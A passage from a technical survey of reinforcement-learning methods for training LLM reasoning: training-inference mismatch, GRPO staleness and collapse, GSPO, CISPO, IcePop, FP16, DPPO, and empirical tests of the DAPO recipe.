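Mixture-of-experts models make this worse. In each layer of such a model, a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts the router picks, and that change affects all later layers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the logits from the two programs. In an ordinary model, the differences were about the size expected from rounding error. In a mixture-of-experts model, most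 were also near zero, but some were very large, and large differences were more common when the two programs chose different experts in more layers.

Weight updates change the routing as well. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model, Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that about 10% of the experts used for the same response changed after each update. *What Broke & Why* reports that an unmodified run on a mixture-of-experts model collapsed at step 10.

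Yu, Zhao and colleagues separate the effect of the updates from that of the software by splitting the full ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}(y_t)}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}(y_t)}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}}_{\rho_t} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}}_{\kappa_t}.$$

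The labels "train" and "gen" show which program computes the probability. Suppose the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.50, the training software gives it 0.55 with the same weights, and an update raises this to 0.66. Then $\rho = 1.2$ and $\kappa = 1.1$, and the full ratio is 1.32. GRPO usually clips $\rho$ and ignores $\kappa$. The training software has to process every finished response one extra time to compute the 0.55, and this takes about a quarter of the total training computation.

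### One token's ratio and a whole response's reward

The reward is for the whole response, so an exact correction for old data would multiply the response's gradient by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio is the product of all the token ratios, and in long responses it varies far too much to use. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000 if every token has a ratio of 1.01, and about 0.00004 if every token has a ratio of 0.99.

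GRPO instead weights each token by its own ratio. Zheng, Liu and colleagues object that importance sampling relies on averaging over many samples from the old distribution, but training uses only one token at each position. A ratio of 1.5 makes that token's gradient 50% larger, whether or not the token affected the reward. They argue that this noise builds up over long responses and that clipping makes it worse.

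This argument is incomplete, because a gradient also averages over thousands of positions and many responses. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give a more precise account. They show that weighting tokens one at a time is a first-order approximation to the exact correction. With rewards between −1 and 1 and responses of at most $T$ tokens, its error in predicting the change in expected reward is at most

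$$2T(T-1)\,D^2,$$

where $D$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions at any position. (Total variation distance is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.) For $T = 1{,}000$ and $D = 0.001$, the bound is about 2, which is as wide as the whole range of rewards and so guarantees nothing. Real errors may be much smaller than the bound. But the bound roughly quadruples when responses double in length, so training on long reasoning leaves less room for stale data.

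### How much staleness GRPO tolerates

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how staleness and the learning rate together cause collapse. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights on 7,500 MATH problems, using 256 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt. The generating GPUs received new weights every $S$ updates, so staleness rose from 0 to $S-1$ and then returned to 0. The runs used plain GRPO with a clip bound of 0.2, a small KL penalty and no other protection against stale data.

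The table shows how many updates each run made before it collapsed. Both models gave the same results.

| Synchronization interval $S$ | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Collapse depends on the product of $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$. Every run with $S\eta$ of at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or above collapsed. Further runs at $S=32$ stayed stable up to $S\eta=2.56\times10^{-6}$. The largest stable learning rate therefore falls roughly as $1/S$, so doubling the interval between synchronizations roughly halves it.

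The time to collapse depends only on the learning rate. In each column, all the runs that collapsed did so after the same number of updates, and that number times $\eta$ was always $3.2\times10^{-5}$. Halving the learning rate of an unstable run therefore doubles the number of updates before it collapses but does not make it stable. Song and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on DAPO's problems with $S=16$, but with a product of $6.4\times10^{-5}$.

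Training reward and test accuracy can both rise before an unstable run collapses, so a long rise in reward does not prove that a run is stable. With $S=32$ and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the 3-billion-weight model collapsed after 320 updates. With a learning rate of $8\times10^{-8}$, it was still stable after about 1,400 updates, although it would have collapsed at 400 if it had followed the pattern of the unstable runs.

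Song and colleagues also checked whether the similarity between successive gradients could warn of a collapse. High similarity means that the updates keep moving the model in the same direction. Near the boundary, the similarity fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only shortly before the collapse, so it gave little warning.

Song and colleagues suggest that stale data biases each update by an amount at most proportional to $S\eta$. If this bias favors the direction in which the policy has recently been moving, then above some threshold the drift sustains itself. The AdamW optimizer normalizes its steps, so a drifting policy moves about the same distance per unit of learning rate, whatever the interval. The policy collapses when it has moved too far for the old responses to provide useful updates. This would account for both laws, but they did not measure the drift itself.

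The collapse times are also approximate. A collapse becomes visible only in the first batch from a damaged policy, so every recorded time is a multiple of $S$. Most settings had a single run, although at each learning rate, three runs of the larger model with $S=32$ collapsed in the same batch. The constants are specific to these models and settings. It is more widely useful to lower the learning rate in proportion when increasing the interval, and to test the chosen setting for as long as the real run will last.

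### Normalization can amplify drift, and clipping opposes it

Dividing by the group's standard deviation is one source of self-reinforcing bias. For large groups, this amounts to multiplying by about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. When the data is stale, $p$ is the success rate at the time of sampling.

Suppose the success rate has since risen from 0.1 to 0.2. The stale factor is 3.33 and the current one would be 2.5, so the update is 33% too large. If the rate had instead fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, the update raising it again would be 25% too small. In both cases the error amplifies the policy's drift. Above a success rate of 0.5, the error slows the drift.

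The effect is weaker in small groups. By Song and colleagues' formula, the update in the first example is only about 10% too large for groups of eight. The effect disappears in groups of two or three, where the division only rescales the learning rate. The formula assumes an exact correction for each response's own probability and leaves out clipping, so it describes only one influence on the drift.

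Clipping works against the drift by removing updates that would push the policy further in the direction it has already moved. But every synchronization resets the ratios to 1, so drift that stays within the clipping bounds can continue over many rounds. Song and colleagues' training runs collapsed even with clipping.

Strict clipping may do harm in mixture-of-experts models. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that the mismatch between training and generation software grew faster when token-level clipping was stronger. It did not find this unusual growth with GSPO, which clips whole responses.

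### One ratio per response: GSPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), the method that Zheng, Liu and colleagues propose, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for each response, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log\rho_{i,t}\right).$$

The objective applies PPO's usual minimum and clipping to $s_i$:

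$$J_{\text{GSPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\!\big(s_i\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right].$$

All tokens in a response now have the same weight, and clipping either keeps or drops the entire response.

Averaging keeps $s_i$ very close to 1, so the clip bounds must be much narrower than GRPO's. Zheng, Liu and colleagues used 0.0003 and 0.0004. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 5 and the others stay at 1, then $s_i$ is 1.0016, which is enough to clip the response if its advantage is positive. *What Broke & Why* warns that runs fail silently when developers forget to rescale the bounds. With GRPO's usual bound of 0.2, the total probability of the 1,000-token response would have to rise by a factor of about $10^{79}$ before it was clipped.

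Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested GSPO on a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, making four updates per batch. GRPO needed Routing Replay to train properly on this model. Routing Replay records which experts the old policy used and makes the new policy use them when the ratios are computed, which takes extra memory and communication. GSPO was stable without it and reached higher accuracy than GRPO with the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about 100 times as many tokens. The Qwen team then used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

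It is less clear that weighting responses by the ratio helps. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model of the same type with GSPO's clipping, once with the response-level weights and once without them. The two learning curves mostly overlapped. This is to be expected with bounds as narrow as Zheng, Liu and colleagues', since the weight of an unclipped response is almost exactly 1. GSPO's benefit probably comes from treating all tokens in a response alike and from dropping responses whose probabilities have changed too much.

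The narrow bounds also allow larger changes in the probability of longer responses. An upper bound of 0.0004 lets the probability of a 1,000-token response rise by 49% and that of a 10,000-token response rise 55-fold.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that GSPO's single ratio for each response hides differences between tokens and that its tight clipping may slow learning. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization*, object that clipping a whole response discards its useful tokens along with the extreme ones. Like GSPO, their method uses a geometric mean, but it clips each token's ratio before averaging. It raised a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 63.4%, compared with 59.3% for GRPO. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the geometric mean, because the new method also used wider clip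 bounds.

GSPO remains in use. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which describes models for writing and answering peer reviews, uses it because GRPO is unstable in large mixture-of-experts models. The paper says GSPO stabilizes the routing. Strictly, GSPO doesn't modify the router and only makes the updates less sensitive to changes in routing.

### Clipped weights that keep every gradient: CISPO

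*MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO) to keep learning from the tokens that PPO's clipping drops. CISPO limits the weight of each token's gradient but never removes the gradient. In the version in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the objective is

$$J_{\text{CISPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\operatorname{sg}\!\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,\hat{A}_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\right].$$

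The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the software treat the weight as a fixed number. For a token with a ratio of 5 in a correct answer, GRPO's gradient weight is 0 and CISPO's is $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. The M2 version has no lower limit other than zero, so a token's weight shrinks as the policy becomes less likely to produce it. For example, at a ratio of 0.1, CISPO's weight is 0.1.

*MiniMax-M1* reports that CISPO reduced variance and stabilized training. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that CISPO had the best asymptotic performance among the algorithms of the preceding year.

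The main objection to CISPO is that a token in a correct answer keeps its full capped weight, so training continues to raise the token's probability however far it has already risen. Qi, Zhou and colleagues found that training with CISPO collapsed both in a small test and on a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model without routing replay. Their results don't necessarily conflict with MiniMax's, because MiniMax also computed M1's output layer at 32-bit precision, which reduces the mismatch between the two programs.

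### Truncated weights and IcePop

GSPO and CISPO were designed to handle the effect of updates. Other methods target the software mismatch, $\kappa$. The direct correction multiplies each token's gradient by $\kappa_t$, but this can make the gradient extremely noisy. When Yu, Zhao and colleagues examined a trained mixture-of-experts model, their upper bound on the gradient's error was more than 20 times as high with exact correction as without it. Most of the higher bound came from a few tokens to which the two programs assigned very different probabilities.

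Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps the weight, while IcePop, the method Ring-1T's developers introduced, drops tokens with extreme weights:

$$\text{TIS: } \min(\kappa_t,\,C), \qquad \text{IcePop: } \begin{cases}\kappa_t & \text{if } \alpha \le \kappa_t \le \beta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each expression multiplies the token's ordinary GRPO term, so GRPO still clips $\rho$. If $\kappa = 8$, TIS with $C = 3$ gives the token a weight of 3, while IcePop with Ring-1T's limits of 0.5 and 5 gives it a weight of 0. IcePop is based on the idea that such a disagreement means the token's gradient is unreliable, so shrinking the gradient is not enough. Ring-1T's developers also prove that under certain conditions the mismatch grows by at least a constant factor with every update.

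In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well truncation works. They used 1,460 MATH problems that a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights already solved 20% to 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% on these training problems, so a failure suggests a problem with the algorithm rather than the model's ability. They ran each method in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat.

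Plain GRPO peaked at 73% in VeRL and 84% in Oat and then collapsed. Adding TIS raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but those runs collapsed too. GSPO lasted longer than GRPO with TIS, although its gradient became invalid after 1,200 steps in VeRL.

Only one correction kept training stable without a change in precision. It computes a single $\kappa$ for the whole response, as the product of the token values, and drops the response if the product exceeds a limit. Training reached 95%, but learning was slow because a product of many ratios is noisy. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) uses a similar method as a baseline, with one weight and one acceptance decision per response.

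In separate experiments, Qi, Zhou and colleagues found that two algorithms collapsed sooner with truncated weights than with untruncated ones. They suspect that truncation mostly weakens rare tokens, whose ratios vary the most. This is compatible with the earlier result, which compared TIS with no correction.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues explain why a fixed limit on $\kappa$ treats tokens unequally. If $\pi_t$ is the training software's probability for the token and $d_t$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, then

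$$\kappa_t = \pi_t + (1-\pi_t)\,e^{d_t}.$$

Take a large disagreement, $e^{d_t} = 10$. If $\pi_t = 0.5$, then $\kappa_t$ is 5.5 and IcePop drops the token. If $\pi_t = 0.99$, it is 1.09 and the token passes, although the programs disagree by the same amount. In their measurements, the spread of $d_t$ hardly depended on how confident the model was, so they set the limit on $d_t$ instead. In terms of $\kappa$, their weight is

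$$\min\!\big(\kappa_t,\ 1+\lambda(1-\pi_t)\big).$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the caps in the two cases are 2 and 1.02. There is no lower limit, because weights below 1 can't make the gradient explode. On three mixture-of-experts models, this method had the highest average over five mathematics benchmarks among the corrections compared. When $\pi_t$ is close to 1, the cap becomes finer than the rounding of the stored probabilities, so those tokens need a safeguard. Without one, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

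*HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), a report on a model that reads text in images, also adopts IcePop as the main reinforcement-learning method and skips an update if no token in the minibatch passes the mask. Wei and colleagues use a version that applies the limits of 0.5 and 5 to the full ratio. Ring-1T's benchmark results don't show how much IcePop contributed, because the developers combined it with many other techniques and switched to ordinary GRPO for the last stage of training.

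### Higher numerical precision

Qi, Liu and colleagues argue that removing the software mismatch is better than correcting for it. Most language-model training uses BF16, a 16-bit number format that covers a very wide range but rounds coarsely. Its smallest number above 1 is about 1.0078. FP16, an older 16-bit format, has a much narrower range but eight times the precision, and its smallest number above 1 is about 1.00098. With finer rounding, small differences between the two programs are less likely to add up over a long response. In their measurements, FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

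In the test on 1,460 problems, a plain policy gradient with importance weights reached 99% in FP16. On AIME 2024 it scored 39%, compared with 34% for the response-level correction in BF16. When all the algorithms ran in FP16, the differences between them nearly vanished.

FP16 also helped in other settings. A 3-billion-weight model derived from Llama became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but trained smoothly in FP16. With DAPO's algorithm on a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the reward rose much faster in FP16. Three algorithms were more stable in FP16 on a mixture-of-experts model.

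Reducing the mismatch has another advantage over correcting the gradient. Developers deploy the finished model on the generation software, but a corrected gradient still optimizes the probabilities that the training software computes. With a smaller mismatch, the deployed model's probabilities are closer to the ones that training optimized.

The main drawback of FP16 is its narrow range. Very small gradients can round to zero, so the software has to scale the loss up before computing gradients and then scale the gradients back down. Qi, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that very large models may also produce numbers too big for the format. A third option, generating in 32-bit precision while training in BF16, was stable in their tests but made generation nearly three times slower.

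Changing the numerical precision doesn't keep samples from becoming outdated, either. The 1,460-problem test used each batch for only four updates, so it provides little evidence about the long synchronization intervals that Song and colleagues studied.

Rounding can also affect the weights themselves, which *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) identifies as a hidden source of mismatch. Near 0.01, neighboring BF16 values are about 0.00006 apart, but a typical update at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ changes a weight by about 0.000001. So if the generation software receives the weights in BF16, most weights in its copy stay the same after an update.

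### Limits on probability change: DPPO

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), from Qi, Zhou and colleagues, keeps the ratio as a weight but no longer uses it to decide which tokens to clip. They argue that the ratio is a poor measure of how much probability has moved. When a token rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, so PPO clips it although only about 1% of the probability has moved. When a token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.808, just above the usual lower bound of 0.8, so PPO keeps lowering its probability although 19% has already moved.

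PPO's test is related to total variation distance, but only loosely. As *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) notes, half the distance of the ratio from 1 is an estimate of the total variation from a single sampled token. DPPO's simplest version measures the change in the sampled token's probability directly. If $w_t = \rho_t\kappa_t$ is the full ratio, DPPO maximizes the sum of $M_t\, w_t \hat{A}_t$ over the tokens, where

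$$M_t = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat{A}_t\,(w_t-1) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \big|\pi^{\text{train}}_\theta(y_t) - \pi^{\text{gen}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)\big| > \delta,\\[4pt] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first condition is the same as in PPO, so DPPO never blocks an update that brings the policies closer together. The second replaces PPO's relative limit with an absolute one, as *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) points out. With $\delta = 0.1$, DPPO would let the rare token's probability in the example keep rising but block the update to the common token's.

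The limit compares the policy's probabilities with those the generation software recorded. When Qi, Zhou and colleagues instead used probabilities recomputed by the training software, a previously stable run collapsed. Using the recorded probabilities also avoids the extra pass over the responses, which saves about 25% of the training compute.

To find out which updates cause collapse, they started from an unstable algorithm without clipping and blocked as few updates as possible. Blocking only tokens in wrong answers whose probability had fallen by more than 0.5 was enough to prevent collapse. With a limit of 0.8, the run still collapsed. The harmful updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. They suggest the likely reason is that strongly penalizing a token the model considers probable damages what it has already learned.

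In five larger experiments on Qwen3 models, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with DAPO's higher upper bound and remained stable, while the competing methods often became unstable or collapsed. On a mixture-of-experts model, DPPO without routing replay outperformed the other methods with routing replay. A version of DPPO that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed similarly to the simple one, so ignoring shifts among the other tokens seems to do little harm.

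A limit on the absolute change in probability gives rare tokens almost no protection, because a token with a probability of 0.01 can fall to nearly zero without crossing a limit of 0.1. DAPO's lower clip bound is meant to prevent this loss of variety. When Qi, Zhou and colleagues removed only the lower bound for tokens with a probability below 0.1, the model learned quickly at first, but its reward later fell as entropy collapsed. Removing both bounds for these tokens worked best, so DPPO may rely on rare tokens gaining probability in correct answers to offset what they lose in wrong ones.

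## What training runs show about the DAPO recipe

DAPO came from an attempt to match a DeepSeek result, and the original evidence for it comes from one series of runs with a single model. Later studies that tested the same techniques on other models and tasks, and with much more compute, had mixed results.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the missing details

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that DeepSeek trained with GRPO. One of them, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3 Base. Its reward added two equally weighted rule-based scores, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Over 10,400 updates, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several answers reached 86.7%.

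In each round, the team sampled 16 responses to each of 512 questions and made 16 updates from them. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and the team replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 updates. When they doubled the 32,768-token response limit after update 8,200, accuracy and response length both jumped.

R1 went through more stages than R1-Zero. The team first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero. GRPO on reasoning tasks raised that score to 74.0% and accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 57.5% to 63.5%. Another round of fine-tuning and a second stage of reinforcement learning brought the AIME score to 79.8%.

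These results show that GRPO can train a strong reasoning model with a KL penalty still in place, but they are less helpful as instructions for training one. For R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, Guo and colleagues report a clip bound of 10, which is 50 times the usual value. With that bound, a probability ratio could rise to 11 before clipping had any effect, and the lower limit would be −9, which no ratio can reach. Guo and colleagues warn that a smaller value cuts off the gradients of many tokens and hurts performance, while a larger one may make training unstable. Their formula uses the ratio for the whole response, whereas DeepSeekMath used one ratio per token, so it is unclear which ratio the bound applied to.

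Outside groups had even less information when they first tried to reproduce R1. In March 2025, *DAPO* said that the reports on OpenAI's and DeepSeek's reasoning models concealed key technical details. Its plain GRPO run reached 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. Other groups had run into similar trouble. The paper attributes its lower score to entropy collapse, noisy rewards and unstable training. The settings Guo and colleagues published in September 2025 are for the much larger V3 model, so they don't explain the 17-point gap.

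### DAPO's own experiment

DAPO's developers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems. Each round had the same numbers of prompts, responses and updates as a round of R1-Zero's training, but the learning rate was $10^{-6}$, a third of R1-Zero's.

They also rewrote the problems so that every answer was an integer. For example, when the original answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, a language model changed the question to ask for $k + m + n$, where the original answer has the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$. The new answer is 19, which a simple program can check without the risk of parsing a formula incorrectly. AIME answers are integers too, so the training problems resembled the test in format.

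The developers then added one technique at a time and kept the earlier ones in place.

| Run | AIME 2024, mean@32 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | – |
| + overlong filtering | 36% | +6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% | +2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41% | +3 |
| + token-level averaging | 42% | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% | +8 |
| DeepSeek's run on the same base model | 47% | – |

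DAPO passed DeepSeek's score with half as many updates, but dynamic sampling generates extra responses for each update, so compute didn't necessarily fall by half. The two runs also used different training data and software, so the three-point lead is weak evidence that DAPO is the better algorithm.

### What a cumulative comparison can show

The 20-point rise from plain GRPO to full DAPO is too large to be sampling noise, so the techniques together helped this model. How much each one contributed is much less certain.

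Each gain depends on which techniques were already in use. Suppose two techniques fix the same problem, and either one adds six points alone, but both together add seven. The first one added would show a gain of six points, and the second a gain of one. Overlong filtering and the soft punishment both deal with answers that run too long, so their gains of six and three points might have been different if they had been added in the opposite order. The table covers six of the 32 possible combinations of the five techniques.

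The test is also small, since AIME 2024 has 30 problems and sampling 32 answers to each gives 960 in total. The one-point gain from token-level averaging is about ten more correct answers. Random variation in sampling gives each score a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 2.3 points. The gains from token-level averaging and Clip-Higher are both smaller than 2.3 points.

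This calculation covers only the randomness in sampling answers. Training is also random, and *DAPO* reports no repeated training runs; its 32 repetitions are evaluations of one trained model. The paper warns that minor changes in data or settings can grow into large differences over a run. Small tests can also mislead. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

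Finally, the experiment covered only one model and one subject, mathematics, though the paper says the method should transfer readily to other tasks.

### Testing the techniques separately

*Part I*, whose subtitle begins "Tricks or Traps?", comes from a team led by researchers at Alibaba. They tested the techniques on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and compared base models with "aligned" versions that Qwen's developers had already fine-tuned. The training sets were easy, medium or hard, and each had 5,000 mathematics problems. Each batch contained eight responses to each of 128 prompts, and the team usually limited each response to about 8,000 tokens. They measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

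The effect of Clip-Higher depended on the starting model. In aligned models, the higher upper bound slowed the loss of entropy and improved accuracy. In base models, it barely changed entropy and lowered accuracy, which seems at odds with DAPO's use of it, since DAPO started from a base model. However, clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in the base models tested here. These experiments also seem to have used about one update per batch, compared with DAPO's 16, so the ratios had less opportunity to change and reach the clipping bounds.

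The best upper bound also varied, from 0.32 for the aligned 4-billion-weight model, the highest value tested, to DAPO's 0.28 for the 8-billion-weight one. With a bound of 0.2, clipping mostly affected connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new line of reasoning. At 0.28 it mostly affected common words such as "is" and "the". The team takes this as a sign that the higher bound lets the policy try more varied arguments.

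Conversely, token-level averaging improved learning speed and accuracy in the 8-billion-weight base model, while the aligned version usually did better with GRPO's per-response average.

Overlong filtering helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens but did little at 20,000, where most truncated answers were repetitive text that never ended. DAPO gained six points from filtering at nearly the same limit, 20,480 tokens. So the limit alone doesn't determine whether filtering helps. It probably also depends on how many truncated answers contain sound reasoning.

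The team also tested training without the division by the standard deviation. On easy problems, nearly all rewards soon became the same, so the standard deviation became very small, and removing the division made training more stable. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference.

From these results, the team built Lite PPO, a recipe with only two techniques. The first subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and the second averages the loss over tokens. Despite its name, Lite PPO has no value model. On the base models, it did better than GRPO and full DAPO. With the smaller model, accuracy under the other two methods peaked and then fell quickly, while Lite PPO kept improving.

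This is good evidence that a small model doesn't need all of DAPO's parts, but weaker evidence that Lite PPO is the better method in general. The team chose its two techniques on the same models and benchmarks it used for the final comparison, which favors Lite PPO. DAPO's settings came from a model at least four times as large, with much longer answers. The results are smoothed accuracy curves, and the shaded bands around them show fluctuation within a run, not differences between repeated runs. The published configuration lists a single random seed. The team cautions that other model families may behave differently.

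### PPO, GRPO and DAPO on the Countdown game

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct only on Countdown puzzles, then tested it on GSM8K, MATH, BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects).

| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
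| MATH | 23.3% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% |
| BBH | 35.3% | 36.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

All three methods improved on the original model, although the training puzzles did not resemble most of the tests. DAPO's lead over GRPO is clearest on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, a 2.5-point lead is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference. Lian reports no repeated runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

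Dynamic sampling did not help in this setting. With it, accuracy on the puzzles peaked around step 75 and then fell behind the run without it, and each step took over 25% longer. Lian's explanation is that the technique can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only poor ones, the best of which then get a positive advantage. That can't happen in DAPO, which discards whole groups and never removes correct responses from a mixed one, so either the explanation is wrong or the software did something different from DAPO's method.

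Other settings mattered about as much as the choice between methods. GRPO did best with a KL coefficient of 0.0075 or 0.01 and clearly worse with DeepSeekMath's 0.04. When the coefficient was very small, GRPO's answers became shorter, sometimes with no reasoning. Groups of four did better than groups of two, and groups of eight only slightly better than groups of four.

Lian also shows how much the evaluation setup can change a score. A different small model, MobileLLM-R1-950M, scored 52.2% on MATH-500 with a limit of 2,500 output tokens and 73.4% with a limit of 16,000. That 21-point difference is as large as the whole gain in DAPO's table, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

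### Large compute budgets

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used more than 400,000 GPU hours to test which techniques still help in long training runs. The team, mostly from Meta, trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 53,000 mathematics problems and measured its accuracy every 100 updates on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection.

The team then fitted a curve to each run that relates accuracy $R$ to compute $C$:

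$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the accuracy at the start, and $A$ is the accuracy at which the curve flattens out. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and a larger $B$ makes the rise steeper. The curve shows learning speed separately from final accuracy, and a method that leads at first can still finish below one with a higher $A$.

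For the team's final recipe, ScaleRL, the fit gives $A = 0.61$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ GPU hours. With these values, the run reaches about 70% of its total gain after 4,000 GPU hours and 97% after 16,000. Most tests of single techniques ended at around 4,000 GPU hours, so their final levels are partly extrapolations.

ScaleRL had a higher projected accuracy than recipes modeled on DeepSeek's GRPO, DAPO, Magistral and MiniMax-M1. The GRPO run became unstable after 6,000 GPU hours as more answers hit the length limit. The DAPO run dropped groups whose responses all got the same reward but did not refill the batch, because refilling left some GPUs waiting for others. To compensate, the team started with 1,280 responses per update instead of 768, and more than 768 remained after filtering. Batch size therefore did not put DAPO at a disadvantage, but the recipes differ in many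 other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one difference.

The tests of single techniques are more informative. The team first added each technique to a GRPO-like baseline that already had DAPO's unequal clip bounds, and later removed each one from the finished recipe. For two of the techniques, the addition and removal tests gave very different results.

| Technique | Added to the baseline | Removed from ScaleRL |
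|---|---|---|
| CISPO's capped weights in place of DAPO's clipping | Much higher final accuracy | Similar final accuracy, slower learning ($B$ of 1.77 instead of 2.01) |
| 32-bit precision in the output layer | Final accuracy up from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference |

The likely reason is that the two changes overlap. The mismatch between the generation and training software hurts DAPO's clipped objective more than CISPO's, and higher precision reduces that mismatch. Each change therefore leaves less for the other to fix. DAPO's table has only the first kind of test, so its eight points for dynamic sampling could likewise shrink or grow under the second kind.

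This study also measured how much results vary by chance. Across three identical runs of ScaleRL, the fitted final accuracy varied by up to 0.015, and the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise. DAPO's gains of one and two points would not count as real by that standard, even on a test with 1,000 problems.

The runs bear on several of DAPO's techniques:

- **Clip-Higher.** With DAPO's objective, raising the upper bound increased final accuracy up to a point and then reduced it. The team settled on 0.26. Changing CISPO's cap from 4 to 5 or 8 made no significant difference, so CISPO needs less tuning.
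- **Dynamic sampling.** Dropping silent groups without replacing them gave a higher final accuracy than keeping them in the average. Permanently removing problems that the policy had solved at least 90% of the time helped as well.
- **Soft overlong punishment.** Using a length penalty in place of the message that time is up brought no improvement.

Runs with 768 and 2,048 responses per update lost entropy at nearly the same rate per step, but training with the larger batch produced much better results on outside tests. This also weakens the idea that higher entropy is valuable in itself.

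Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model affected final accuracy more than most algorithmic choices did. Increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 responses raised $A$ from 0.61 to 0.645, as did extending the length limit to about 32,000 tokens. Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, reached 0.71 and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. Varying the group size from 8 to 32 made hardly any difference when the total number of responses was fixed.

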